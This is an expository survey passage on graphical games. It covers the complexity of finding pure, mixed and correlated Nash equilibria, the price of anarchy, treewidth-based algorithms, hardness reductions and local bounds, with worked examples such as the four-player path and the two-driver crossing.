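Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria: Complete Characterization of Hard and Easy Graphical Games*, asked whether anything other than small treewidth can make a class of graphs easy. They allow one player to influence another without being influenced in return, and they bound the number of players who influence any one player. A player who influences nobody can be removed, since it can always choose a best response after the others have chosen. This may leave other players who influence nobody, and they can be removed in the same way. Jiang and Safari proved that the existence of a pure Nash equilibrium is decidable in polynomial time exactly when the graphs that remain after all these removals have bounded treewidth. The proof assumes FPT ≠ W[1], a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

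The hardness half of the proof requires building difficult games on whatever graphs the class contains. The players try to encode a solution to a hard problem, and each also has two "failure" actions. A player who sees an error in its neighbourhood must play one, which forces the players it influences to do the same. The failure eventually reaches a cycle where one player wants to differ from its predecessor and all the others want to copy theirs, so there is no equilibrium.

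This theorem is consistent with the result for treewidth of order log n because Daskalakis fixes the number of actions, while Jiang and Safari allow any number.

The characterisation covers only the existence of equilibria, and it does not carry over to welfare when influence runs one way. In the previous section's formula-evaluating games, an equilibrium always exists, even if influence runs only from the variables towards the root. But if the root earns less when the formula is true and everyone else earns the same in all equilibria, we can tell from the lowest equilibrium welfare whether the formula is satisfiable, so computing that welfare is NP-hard. Players who influence nobody do not affect whether an equilibrium exists, but their payoffs count towards welfare.

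When influence runs both ways, only players without neighbours can be set aside, and finding the lowest equilibrium welfare is easy on the same graphs as deciding whether an equilibrium exists. If the treewidth and the number of neighbours are bounded, the recurrence over bags finds the lowest welfare in polynomial time. Conversely, any algorithm that finds the lowest welfare also decides existence. For connected graphs, this extends to the price of anarchy. The construction with the action "out" leaves the graph unchanged, so an algorithm that approximated the price of anarchy within any fixed factor on some class of graphs would also decide existence on that class. Bounded treewidth is therefore necessary even for a rough estimate, again assuming FPT ≠ W[1].

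### A shortcut that does not work

The simplest way to build bags for the joined graph is to take a decomposition of the original graph and add each player's neighbours to every bag that contains the player. This multiplies the bag size by up to Δ + 1, so the running time grows roughly as α^((Δ+1)·tw), where tw is the treewidth of the original graph. In 2015, Thomas and van Leeuwen claimed a running time of α^(O(tw)) times a polynomial in the input length. As far as Lampis and Lu know, researchers accepted this as the best known result until Lampis and Lu found the error.

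Thomas and van Leeuwen's algorithm stores each player's action and its best response to the neighbours already processed, and then forgets those neighbours. But a best response can depend on a combination of forgotten neighbours and neighbours still to come. Lampis and Lu give a four-player example:

- Players 1 and 4 are not neighbours, and they earn the same whatever happens.
- Player 2 wants to match player 3 if players 1 and 4 agree, and to differ from it if they disagree.
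- Player 3 wants to differ from player 2 if players 1 and 4 agree, and to match it if they disagree.

One of players 2 and 3 always wants to match and the other always wants to differ, so there is no pure equilibrium. When the algorithm discards player 1's action, it has not yet reached player 4, so it cannot rule out any combination of actions for players 2 and 3. When it reaches player 4, it no longer has player 1's action and wrongly reports that an equilibrium exists.

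Lampis and Lu also prove that deciding existence is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the treewidth, even with two actions per player, so a repair is unlikely. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input length, for some function f. W[1]-hard problems are believed not to have such algorithms.

Their proof starts from a standard W[1]-hard problem, in which a graph's nodes are divided into k groups of n and one node must be chosen from each group so that every two chosen nodes are linked. For each group, the game has about log₂ n players with two actions each, whose actions encode the chosen node in binary. For each pair of groups, another player checks whether the two chosen nodes are linked. If they are not, two further players start a game in which one tries to match the other's action and the other tries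 to differ, which rules out an equilibrium.

Every link in the game's graph involves one of these checking players or their helpers. There are at most 3k² of them, so the treewidth is at most 3k², however large n is. An algorithm that took time 2^(O(tw)) times a polynomial would therefore solve the original problem in time f(k) times a polynomial. The checking players have about 2 log₂ n neighbours, so their payoff tables stay polynomial in n. But the number of neighbours still grows with n, and the claimed algorithm was supposed to handle this growth efficiently.

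### Storing only the smaller half

The exponent (Δ+1)·tw can be reduced. It is easiest to see why in a path decomposition, which is a tree decomposition whose bags form a path. The smallest width of such a decomposition is the pathwidth, pw, which is at least the treewidth.

As we go through the bags from left to right, some neighbours of a player in the current bag have already appeared and others have not. The simple method adds all of them to the bag. Lampis and Lu add only the smaller group, which has at most Δ/2 members. At first, these are the neighbours that have already appeared, which stay in the bags until the changeover. After that, they are the neighbours still to come, which enter the bags early. At the changeover, Lampis and Lu insert one extra bag with the player's whole neighbourhood, and the algorithm checks the player's best response there.

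In a branching tree, three branches can meet at a bag, each containing a third of a player's neighbours. The method must then store two thirds of the neighbours instead of half. The table below gives the leading factors for two actions, three neighbours per player and a decomposition of width 10.

| Method | Exponent of α | Leading factor |
|---|---|---|
| All neighbours | (Δ+1)·tw | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion |
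| Smaller group, tree decomposition | ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw | 2^30, about 1.1 billion |
| Smaller group, path decomposition | ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋·pw | 2^20, about 1 million |

The third method is not always the fastest, because a graph's pathwidth can be much larger than its treewidth. With three neighbours per player, it has the smaller exponent as long as the pathwidth is less than 1.5 times the treewidth.

For pathwidth, Lampis and Lu show that further progress is unlikely. The usual algorithm for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable takes time 2^pw, up to polynomial factors, where pw is the pathwidth of a graph that describes the formula. The pw-SETH conjecture states that no algorithm can reduce the base from 2 to a smaller constant. They prove that for any odd Δ of at least 3, the base α in α^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋·pw) can be reduced exactly when this conjecture is false.

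Lampis and Lu leave open the corresponding result for even Δ. For treewidth, a gap remains between the upper bound's factor of 2Δ/3 and the lower bound's Δ/2. Most problems are equally hard for pathwidth and treewidth, but they suspect that this one is an exception. They found graphs whose joined graphs need bags as large as their method produces, so any faster algorithm would have to avoid using the joined graph's decomposition.

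Lampis and Lu's theorems are about whether an equilibrium exists, but their upper bounds also apply to computing welfare. Their algorithms build a decomposition of the joined graph in which each player's whole neighbourhood lies in some bag, so we can compute the player's payoff and check its best response within that bag. For each joint action of a bag, we can therefore store the lowest or highest total payoff instead of a yes or no. This takes the same number of entries and only some extra arithmetic. We can compute the welfare optimum with the same bags by dropping the best-response conditions. The lower bounds also apply to finding the worst or best equilibrium.

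### Payoffs that add up over links

These running times all assume that a player's payoffs can depend on its neighbours' actions in any way. If payoffs are sums over links, an algorithm needs much less information. *Minimum Stable Cut and Treewidth* (Lampis, 2021) studies games in which each player chooses one of two sides and earns the total weight of its links to players on the other side. A pure equilibrium always exists, and each player in it earns at least half of its total link weight, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. A cycle of four players with equal link weights reaches this limit. In one equilibrium, two adjacent players choose one side and the remaining two choose the other, so only two of the four links cross, though all four could.

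An algorithm can check a best response in these games from the total weight of a player's crossing links, rather than the action of each neighbour. With equal weights, this total is between 0 and Δ, and the running time falls to Δ^(O(tw)) times a polynomial. With whole-number weights up to W, the running time is (Δ·W)^(O(tw)) times a polynomial.

Finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard even on some very simple trees when the weights are large numbers. Take a central player with n branches of two links each, where both links in branch i have weight x_i, and let the x_i add up to 2B. In any equilibrium, the outer links all cross, which contributes 2B. At least half the weight at the centre must cross too, so the total crossing weight is at least 3B. It equals 3B only if the x_i can be divided into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they can is a classic NP-hard problem. This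 is compatible with the fast algorithm for trees because the input here is a short list of weights, while a full payoff table for the centre would have 2^(n+1) entries.

Finding the worst equilibrium is also NP-hard with equal weights if the graph is complicated enough. Lampis starts from a graph whose nodes have at most three links each, puts a new player in the middle of every link, and attaches three leaves to each original node. Each leaf always takes the opposite side from its neighbour, so the original players are content on either side. A middle player has two crossing links if its neighbours are on the same side and one if they are on opposite sides. The worst equilibrium therefore puts as many pairs of players linked in the original graph as possible on opposite sides, and finding such a division is NP-hard.

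This result also applies to the matching games with zero-one payoffs. The graphs in Lampis's proof are bipartite, so the players form two groups with links only between them. If we swap the names of the two actions in one group, every player who wanted to differ from its neighbours now wants to match them. Finding the worst equilibrium of a zero-one matching game is therefore NP-hard even when nobody has more than six neighbours. The exact price of anarchy is also hard to compute, even though it is known to lie between 1 and 2 and the optimum is simply for everyone to choose the same action.

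Lampis also gives an approximation that is fast whenever the treewidth is small, regardless of the weights and the number of neighbours. It finds an outcome in which no player could raise its payoff by more than a factor of 1 + ε, and the welfare is no higher than in the worst exact equilibrium. Dividing the optimum by this welfare gives an upper bound on the price of anarchy. There is no obvious way to turn the outcome into an exact equilibrium.

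### Grids and other graphs of large treewidth

A square grid of L × L players has treewidth L, so exact methods soon become too slow as L grows. If we go through the grid row by row, a bag has to contain 2L + 1 players, or about two full rows. For a 10 × 10 grid, each bag then has about 2 million joint actions if players have two actions each, and more than 4 trillion if they have four.

In *A Study on the Stability and Efficiency of Graphical Games*, Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2013) tested general-purpose solvers on such games. One of their examples is a town on a grid, where each landowner builds a garden, housing, a factory or a shopping mall, and the payoff depends on what is built on the four adjacent blocks. In the experiments, they drew all payoffs independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

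They compared three ways to look for a pure equilibrium. The first translates the game into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments. The formula has a variable for each player and action, and a clause that forbids each combination of neighbouring actions in which a player is not giving a best response. The second writes similar conditions as linear inequalities for an integer-programming solver, and the third is the junction tree algorithm. On grids with two actions per player, the SAT solver took almost no time and was much faster than the other two. However, it only gives a yes-or-no answer. Ismaili and colleagues used integer programming for questions about welfare.

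Large random games often have no pure equilibrium, and then the price of anarchy is undefined. On paths and binary trees, the probability that such an equilibrium exists falls towards zero as the number of players grows. Ismaili and colleagues observed the same on grids with two or three actions. With four actions, the probability on grids seemed to level off at about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

Even when there was no equilibrium, the players could get close to one. Ismaili and colleagues computed the smallest possible share of players not playing a best response. This share settled between 3% and 6% on large paths and binary trees, and was below 2% on grids. Someone who wanted a stable outcome on a path of 200 players might therefore have to dictate the actions of only about 10. These shares depend only on which actions are best responses, not on the size of the payoffs, but games with structured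 payoffs could still give different results from random ones.

The size of the payoffs does matter if we ask how much the least satisfied player could gain by switching. On a path of 200 players with two actions each, some player could still raise its payoff by about 50% in the best outcome. With four actions each, the possible gain fell below 10%.

Tolerating some dissatisfaction can also allow higher welfare. Ismaili and colleagues measure stability by the lowest ratio, over all players, between a player's payoff and the most it could get by switching alone. This ratio is 1 in a pure equilibrium. They alternate between two integer programs, one that maximises welfare for a required level of stability and one that maximises stability for a required level of welfare. The result is a short list of outcomes that approximates every possible trade-off. On 7 × 7 grids, they computed lists at several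 levels of precision, the finest within 0.2% for stability and 1% for welfare. Maximising a weighted sum of stability and welfare would have missed some of these outcomes.

The first program finds the best pure equilibrium, and hence the price of stability, when the required stability is set to 1. Minimising welfare under the same constraints gives the price of anarchy. Integer programming can give exact answers on graphs where the tables would be too large, but may take exponential time in the worst case.

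## Mixed and correlated equilibria

A game without a pure equilibrium has no price of anarchy as defined so far. If players may randomise, every game has an equilibrium, and the worst is the one with the lowest expected welfare.

Allowing mixed and correlated equilibria can change the price of anarchy even in games that have pure equilibria. A pure equilibrium is a mixed equilibrium in which each player picks one action with certainty. A mixed equilibrium is a special case of a correlated equilibrium, in which an outsider may coordinate the players' random choices. Each wider definition keeps the old equilibria and may add new ones, so the lowest equilibrium welfare cannot rise and the highest cannot fall. Randomising cannot give higher welfare than the best joint action, so the optimum stays the same. The price of anarchy therefore cannot fall, and the price of stability cannot rise.

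### Coin tosses on the path

If every player on the four-player path tosses a fair coin to choose an action, each neighbour matches either action half the time, so no player can gain by deviating. Under the zero-one payoffs, each of the three links matches half the time and counts twice, so the expected welfare is 3. The worst pure equilibrium has a welfare of 4, so allowing mixed equilibria raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 2. Under the signed payoffs, the expected welfare is 0 and the price of anarchy rises from 3 to infinity.

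In matching games with zero-one payoffs, no mixed equilibrium is worse than the one in which every player tosses a fair coin. A player with d neighbours can earn d/2 on average by tossing a coin, whatever the neighbours do, so it must earn at least that much in any equilibrium. Summing over all players gives a total payoff of at least the number of links, and full agreement gives twice that number. The mixed price of anarchy is therefore exactly 2 on every graph with at least one link. Finding the worst pure equilibrium of these games is NP-hard, whereas allowing mixed equilibria makes the price of anarchy trivial to compute, though it rarely helps this much in other games.

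The path also has infinitely many mixed equilibria. Let player 1 play + and players 3 and 4 play −. Player 2's neighbours disagree, so player 2 is indifferent and can play + with any probability from 1/2 to 1 without giving player 1 or player 3 a reason to switch. An algorithm can't list these equilibria one by one, so it needs a compact description of all of them.

### Best-response policies

Elkind and colleagues use a description that Kearns and colleagues proposed for trees whose players have two actions each. It resembles the tables for pure equilibria, with probabilities in place of actions. A player's best-response policy is the set of pairs (parent's probability, player's probability) for which the player's subtree can be in equilibrium with the parent's probability held fixed. Each policy is a union of rectangles, many of which are just line segments.

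On the path, let q_i be the probability that player i plays +, and let player 4 be the root. Player 1's policy has three segments:

- q_1 = 0 if q_2 is at most 1/2
- q_1 = 1 if q_2 is at least 1/2
- any q_1 if q_2 is exactly 1/2

Player 2's policy has five segments. For any q_3, player 2 can play + with probability q_2 = 0, 1/2 or 1. If q_3 = 1, q_2 can also take any value from 0 to 1/2, and if q_3 = 0, it can take any value from 1/2 to 1. The last segment contains the infinite family above.

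The method computes the policies in one pass up the tree. In a second pass, down from the root, each player picks probabilities for its children that are compatible with its own. On a path, each step adds at most two new rectangle edges along the axis that matters for the next step, so the policies stay polynomial in size and the method finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. On some trees the number of rectangles grows exponentially, even if no player has many neighbours. Littman, Kearns and Singh had published what they believed was a polynomial-time algorithm for all two-action trees. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg showed that it does not work and that the natural repair takes exponential time, as Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani recount in *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-Hard*.

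### Irrational probabilities

The best equilibrium can be hard to write down even when all the equilibria are available in a compact form. Elkind and colleagues give an example with integer payoffs and three players on a path, U–V–W. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and u, v and w are their probabilities of choosing 1.

U always earns 0. W earns 1 for differing from V and 0 otherwise. V's payoffs make it indifferent exactly when w = (u + 1)/(u + 2). If V chose 1 more than half the time, W would always choose 0, and V would then strictly prefer 0. If V chose 1 less than half the time, the same reasoning would apply in reverse. So v = 1/2 in every equilibrium, w = (u + 1)/(u + 2), and u can be anything. V then earns w(3 − u) and W earns 1/2, which gives

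expected welfare = (3 − u)(u + 1)/(u + 2) + 1/2.

The welfare is highest when the probability u is √5 − 2 (about 0.236), where it equals 6.5 − 2√5 (about 2.03). Both values are irrational.

The worst equilibrium of this game is at u = 1, with a welfare of 11/6, but changing V's payoff can make the worst equilibrium irrational too. Adding a term that depends only on the actions of U and W does not change the equilibria, and a suitable term changes V's equilibrium payoff from w(3 − u) to 3 − w(3 − u). The lowest equilibrium welfare is then 2√5 − 2.5, at u = √5 − 2. The best joint action has a welfare of 3, so the price of anarchy is 3/(2√5 − 2.5), which is irrational and about 1.52.

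For any number between 0 and 1 that is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, Elkind and colleagues construct a game on a path in which some player must use exactly that probability in every welfare-maximising equilibrium. The path's length is proportional to the lowest degree of any such polynomial with that root. They chain together copies of the three-player game so that the welfare becomes a sum of fractions that depend on one free probability, then choose the coefficients to put the maximum at the required number. Yet every two-action game on a tree also has some equilibrium in which all the probabilities are rational.

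### Exact equilibria with nearly the best or worst welfare

An algorithm can still get as close as we like. For a path, Elkind and colleagues restrict each player to a finite set of probabilities: the multiples of a small step δ and the edges of the rectangles in its policies. They then round every probability in a best equilibrium down to the nearest allowed value. Because the edges are allowed values, each pair of neighbouring probabilities stays in its rectangle, so the result is still an exact equilibrium.

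If no payoff exceeds P in absolute value, the rounding changes each player's expected payoff by at most 24Pδ. A step δ below ε/(24nP) keeps the total change below ε. The algorithm then searches the allowed values using a table similar to the one for pure equilibria, in time proportional to n⁴P³/ε³. For 10 players with payoffs up to 1 and an error of 0.1, each player needs more than 2,400 grid points. The method extends to trees in which each player has a bounded number of neighbours, as long as the policies stay polynomial in size. It can also look for an equilibrium in which each player earns at least a prescribed amount, to within ε.

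The bound on the rounding error holds in both directions, so the method also works for the worst equilibrium if we replace the maximum in the table by a minimum. The result is an exact equilibrium whose welfare is at most ε above the lowest. Dividing the optimum by that welfare slightly underestimates the price of anarchy, but when the lowest welfare is close to zero, a small error can change the ratio greatly. Elkind and colleagues get a relative guarantee for the best equilibrium if all payoffs are positive and the largest is at most polynomially larger than the smallest. Their calculation works for the worst equilibrium too.

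They require exact equilibria because an approximate equilibrium, in which players may still gain a little by switching strategies, can have much higher welfare than any exact one and so set an unrealistic benchmark. Similarly, the worst approximate equilibrium might be much worse than anything the players would actually settle on.

### When even one equilibrium is hard to find

All of this relies on two actions per player. With more actions, finding any mixed equilibrium can be hard, even on a path.

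The right measure of this difficulty is PPAD, a class of search problems based on following a path, rather than NP-completeness, because an equilibrium always exists. The problem that defines PPAD involves an exponentially large directed graph in which each node has at most one link in and one link out, and a short program that computes any node's links. Given one node where a path starts, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node exists because the path from the first node must end somewhere, but following it could take exponentially many steps. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, and most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

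Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games on trees with 20 actions per player, and on paths with 400. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a fixed point of a function on the unit square, where the function is computed by a circuit of simple arithmetic gates. Earlier proofs used one player per gate, which produced graphs with cycles. Deligkas and colleagues rearrange the circuit so that every level has a constant number of gates, and use one player's mixed strategy to encode each level. The players form a path with one extra player attached to each node, and a further step turns this graph into a plain path.

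For pure equilibria on the same graphs, the table method checks at most 400³, or 64 million, combinations per player when each player has 400 actions. That is slow, but the total grows only in proportion to the length of the path. Allowing mixed equilibria guarantees that a worst equilibrium exists, but makes a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it on these paths unlikely.

### Approximate equilibria

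In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If everyone has two actions, tossing a fair coin never costs a player more than 1/2, so a 1/2-equilibrium is trivial to find. The results for smaller values of ε depend on how the payoffs combine:

| Games | Hard | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical, two actions | every ε below 1/2 | ε = 1/2 |
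| Polymatrix, two actions | every ε below about 0.088 | ε = 0.191 |
| Polymatrix on trees, constant number of actions | exact equilibrium, from 20 actions | every fixed ε above 0 |

*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) gives the algorithm for 0.191, improving on the previous record of 0.2. All players start out undecided. If one of a player's two actions is at least as good as the other whatever probabilities between 0.191 and 0.809 the undecided players use, the player is fixed to play that action with probability 0.809. The algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes, and the players who are still undecided then play each action with probability 0.5.

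A settled player chooses the wrong action with probability p = 0.191, so it loses at most p. For an undecided player, the better action depends on what the other undecided players do, so neither action can be much better than the other when they all toss coins. This limits its loss to (1 − 2p)/(4(1 − p)). The two limits are equal at p = (3 − √5)/4, which is just under 0.191.

Another compromise is to leave some players out of equilibrium. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give an algorithm for games in which each player has a constant number of actions and depends on at most two others. If influence were always mutual, such a game would consist only of paths and cycles, but one-way influence allows much more complex graphs. The algorithm removes some players and fixes their actions arbitrarily. The remaining players form groups of at most about log₂ n, and two players are in the same group only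 if each influences the other, directly or through others. The algorithm solves the groups one at a time, starting with those that no other group influences. Each remaining player ends up playing an exact best response if the game is polymatrix, and can gain at most ε by changing strategy in other graphical games.

The algorithm removes at most n/4 of the n players, plus a number proportional to n/log n. In very large games, it therefore satisfies at least almost three quarters of the players. But the second term shrinks slowly as a fraction of n, so the algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy only 35% of the players in a game of 1,000, and 55% in a game of a million.

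No such algorithm can satisfy nearly every player in all polymatrix games unless PPAD problems are easy. In an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium, all but a fraction δ of the players can gain at most ε by changing strategy (Golowich, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, 2026). According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein showed that if their "PCP for PPAD" conjecture holds, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constants ε and δ. Their result covers games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026.

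These algorithms find some approximate equilibrium but do not control its welfare. *Computing Constrained Approximate Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2017) shows how to find approximate equilibria that meet certain extra constraints when the graph has bounded treewidth and each player has at most logarithmically many actions. The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent grows like a power of log n.

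### Letting someone coordinate the players

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately advises each player to play its part. Following the advice must be a best response for each player, given what the advice reveals about the others. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003), in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*, mention the traffic light as the usual everyday example.

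Coordination can also lower welfare. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. If both yield, each earns 6. If only one goes, that driver earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both go, neither earns anything. In the two pure equilibria, exactly one driver goes, and welfare is 9. In the only other Nash equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver yields with probability 2/3, and expected welfare is about 9.33.

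Now suppose that with probability 0.2 a mediator tells both drivers to go, and with probability 0.4 each it tells only the first or only the second to go. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other will go, and yields. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3, and is indifferent between going and yielding. This is therefore a correlated equilibrium, with an expected welfare of only 0.8 · 9 = 7.2.

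| Game | Pure price of anarchy | Mixed | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-player path, zero-one | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Four-player path, signed | 3 | infinite | infinite |
| Two drivers | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

The worst correlated equilibrium matters even without a mediator. Players who adjust repeatedly to past play using certain learning rules approach the set of correlated equilibria, so the lowest welfare in that set limits how badly they can do in the long run. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, also point out that the worst correlated equilibrium bounds the price of anarchy for narrower kinds of equilibrium.

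### The linear program

Let p(x) be the probability of the joint action x, and let u_i(b, x_−i) be player i's payoff if it switches to b while the others stick to x. The worst correlated equilibrium solves this linear program:

minimise Σ_x p(x)·W(x)

subject to Σ_{x: x_i = a} p(x)·[u_i(x) − u_i(b, x_−i)] ≥ 0 for every player i and all actions a and b,

with Σ_x p(x) = 1 and every p(x) ≥ 0.

The constraint for i, a and b prevents player i from gaining by playing b when the mediator recommends a. The whole program is linear in p. Mixed equilibria would add a nonlinear requirement, that p(x) be the product of the players' separate probabilities. A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but this one has a variable for every joint action. With 100 players and two actions each, it has 2^100 variables and only 200 incentive constraints.

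Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a correlated equilibrium in graphical games and many other compactly described games. It also proves that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

Finding the worst correlated equilibrium is also NP-hard, by a reduction from Max-Cut, the problem Lampis used for pure equilibria. Given any graph, the reduction treats each node as a player with two actions and adds a new player in the middle of each link. The new player gets a payoff of 1 if its two neighbours choose the same action and 0 otherwise, while the original players always get 0. No player can affect its own payoff, so every distribution over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium. Welfare is lowest when the players' actions divide the original graph into two sides with as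 many links as possible between them, which is a maximum cut.

### Probabilities for neighbourhoods

When the graph is a tree, Kakade and colleagues avoid the exponential number of variables. A player's expected payoff and incentives depend only on the probabilities of the joint actions in its neighbourhood. Their program therefore has a variable for each joint action of each neighbourhood, and the incentive constraints keep the same form. Extra constraints ensure that overlapping neighbourhoods give the same probability to each joint action of the players they share. A 20-player path with two actions per player needs 152 variables instead of 1,048,576.

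The solution is useful only if some distribution over all the players fits these local probabilities. On a tree there always is one. Kakade and colleagues obtain it by multiplying the neighbourhood probabilities and dividing by the probabilities of the linked pairs. For the four-player path, this simplifies to

p(x) = P(x_1, x_2, x_3) · P(x_2, x_3, x_4) / P(x_2, x_3).

The mediator can draw the first three players' actions together and then draw player 4's action given those of players 2 and 3. Minimising the expected welfare over the local probabilities gives the worst correlated equilibrium exactly.

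On graphs with cycles, local probabilities can agree wherever they overlap and still not come from any joint distribution. For example, suppose five players form a ring and every neighbourhood plays +−+ or −+−, with probability 1/2 each. The overlaps agree, but five players in a ring can't all differ from both neighbours. The program then allows solutions that no mediator could carry out, so its minimum may be too low. The resulting price of anarchy may therefore be too high, but it is still a valid upper bound.

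A tree decomposition of the joined graph removes the problem. The variables are now the probabilities of each bag's joint actions, and the distributions for neighbouring bags must match on the players they share. The mediator draws the actions in one bag first and then works outwards, drawing the actions of each bag's new players conditional on those already drawn. The program has as many variables as the earlier tables had entries, so its size is polynomial when the width and the number of actions are bounded.

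### Putting a price on deviations

Jiang and Leyton-Brown take another route, through the dual of the full program. A dual program swaps variables and constraints, so this one has few variables and exponentially many constraints. Each variable is a non-negative price y_i(a, b) on player i's switch from a to b. For the worst equilibrium, the prices define an adjusted welfare:

W_y(x) = W(x) + Σ_i Σ_b y_i(x_i, b) · [u_i(b, x_−i) − u_i(x)].

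The bracketed term is player i's gain from switching. In a correlated equilibrium these gains are zero or negative on average, so the average adjusted welfare is no higher than the average welfare. The lowest adjusted welfare of any joint action is therefore a lower bound on the welfare of every correlated equilibrium, and the dual program maximizes this bound over its variables.

For the two drivers, we give a weight of 1.8 to switching from "go" to "yield" and 0 to the reverse. When both go, welfare is 0 and each would gain 2 by yielding, so the adjusted welfare is 0 + 1.8 · (2 + 2) = 7.2. When only one goes, welfare is 9 and that driver would lose 1 by yielding, so the adjusted welfare is 9 − 1.8 · 1 = 7.2. When both yield, it is 12. Therefore no correlated equilibrium can have a welfare below 7.2, and the mediator's plan above attains this bound.

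The ellipsoid method can solve the dual without listing its constraints, provided that another algorithm can find the joint action with the lowest adjusted welfare for any given values of the dual variables. This second problem has no incentive constraints, and on graphs of bounded treewidth it can be solved with the same tables used to compute the welfare optimum. The result is an equilibrium in which the mediator chooses among only polynomially many joint actions. In practice, Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest using the simplex method and adding joint actions to the program only as needed.

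Their approach also covers polymatrix games on trees where some players have many neighbours. The local program is too large for these games. If every player has two actions, a player with 50 neighbours would need 2^51 variables, even though 50 small tables describe its payoffs. The adjusted welfare is still a sum over links, so once we fix a player's action, we can choose the best action for each child separately. This keeps the running time polynomial.

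This separation does not hold for pure equilibria, because whether a player's action is a best response depends on all the player's children at once. This is why Lampis could show that finding the worst pure equilibrium is NP-hard on a simple tree with large link weights. Finding the worst correlated equilibrium on the same tree takes only polynomial time.

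## Bounds that do not require finding the equilibria

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even roughly estimate the price of anarchy for every graphical game. But we can bound the ratio without finding any equilibrium. In an equilibrium, every player earns at least what it would get by switching to any other action. If we choose that other action well for each player and add up the resulting inequalities, we can often show that the total payoff cannot be very low.

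Most proofs of this kind cover a whole class of games. The price of anarchy of a class is the smallest number that no game's ratio in the class exceeds. For two-action matching games with zero-one payoffs, it is 2. A bound for the class applies even when the graph is unknown, but it can be far above the ratio of a particular game. On a triangle, for example, the only pure equilibria are the two in which all players choose the same action, so the ratio is 1.

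### Small groups in fixed surroundings

Ben-Zwi and Ronen bound the price of anarchy of a single game by studying small parts of it in *The Local and Global Price of Anarchy of Graphical Games* (2008). A journal version, *Local and global price of anarchy of graphical games*, appeared in 2011.

Take a set S of players and fix the actions of all their neighbours outside S. The players in S then have a smaller game among themselves, with its own optimum and its own equilibria. The local price of anarchy of S is the highest price of anarchy of this smaller game, over all actions of the outside neighbours. (Ben-Zwi and Ronen divide the worst equilibrium by the optimum, so we invert their numbers.)

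Now choose several sets that together contain all the players. We call a player an inner member of a set if the player and all its neighbours belong to the set. Suppose that

- no payoff is ever negative,
- every set has a local price of anarchy of at most a,
- every player is an inner member of at least one set, and
- no player belongs to more than β sets.

Then the price of anarchy of the whole game is at most aβ.

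To prove this, let x be the worst equilibrium of the whole game, and let M(S) be the highest total payoff that the inner members of S can get. All neighbours of the inner members are in S, so the players in S can reach this total whatever everyone else does. The other members of S earn at least 0, so the optimum of the smaller game is at least M(S). In x, no member of S gains by switching alone, so their actions are an equilibrium of the smaller game. The players in S therefore earn at least M(S)/a in x.

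We then sum over all the sets. The sum of the sets' payoffs in x counts each player at most β times, so it is at most β·W(x). The sum of the M(S) is at least the optimal welfare W*, because every player is an inner member of at least one set and no payoff is negative. Therefore β·W(x) ≥ W*/a, so W*/W(x) ≤ aβ.

For the four-player path with zero-one payoffs, we can use the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Players 1 and 2 are the inner members of the first set. If player 4 plays +, the smaller game has three pure equilibria:

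| Actions of players 1, 2 and 3 | Total payoff | Payoff of inner members |
|---|---|---|
| +++ | 5 | 3 |
| −−− | 4 | 3 |
| −−+ | 3 | 2 |

The best total is 5, so the local price of anarchy is 5/3. By symmetry, the other set has the same local price of anarchy. Players 2 and 3 belong to both sets, so β = 2 and the bound is 10/3, or about 3.3. The true ratio is 1.5.

### How much the overlap costs

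In some games, the bound aβ is almost exact. Ben-Zwi and Ronen show this with a game on a connected graph in which every player has d neighbours and chooses 0 or 1. For some number γ above 1, a player earns

- 1 if it and all its neighbours choose 1,
- 1/γ if it chooses 1 and some but not all of its neighbours do,
- 1/γ if it and all its neighbours choose 0, and
- 0 otherwise.

If everyone chooses 0, a player who switched alone would earn 0, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone chose 1, each player would earn γ times what they earn when everyone chooses 0, so the price of anarchy is γ.

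The bound uses one set for each player, consisting of that player and its neighbours, so each player belongs to d + 1 sets. The worst case for a set is that everyone outside it chooses 0. If all members choose 0 too, they earn (d + 1)/γ in total. If they all choose 1, the player in the middle earns 1 and the d others earn 1/γ each. The local price of anarchy is therefore (γ + d)/(d + 1), and multiplying by d + 1 gives a bound of γ + d. On a long ring with γ = 100, the bound is 102 and the true ratio is 100.

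The bound is much looser if only a few players belong to many sets. For example, a large grid that wraps around at the edges can be divided into blocks of k × k players, with each set consisting of a block and the 4k players who border it. A player in the corner of a block belongs to three sets, so β = 3, but the average player belongs to only 1 + 4/k sets. When k = 40, this average is 1.1.

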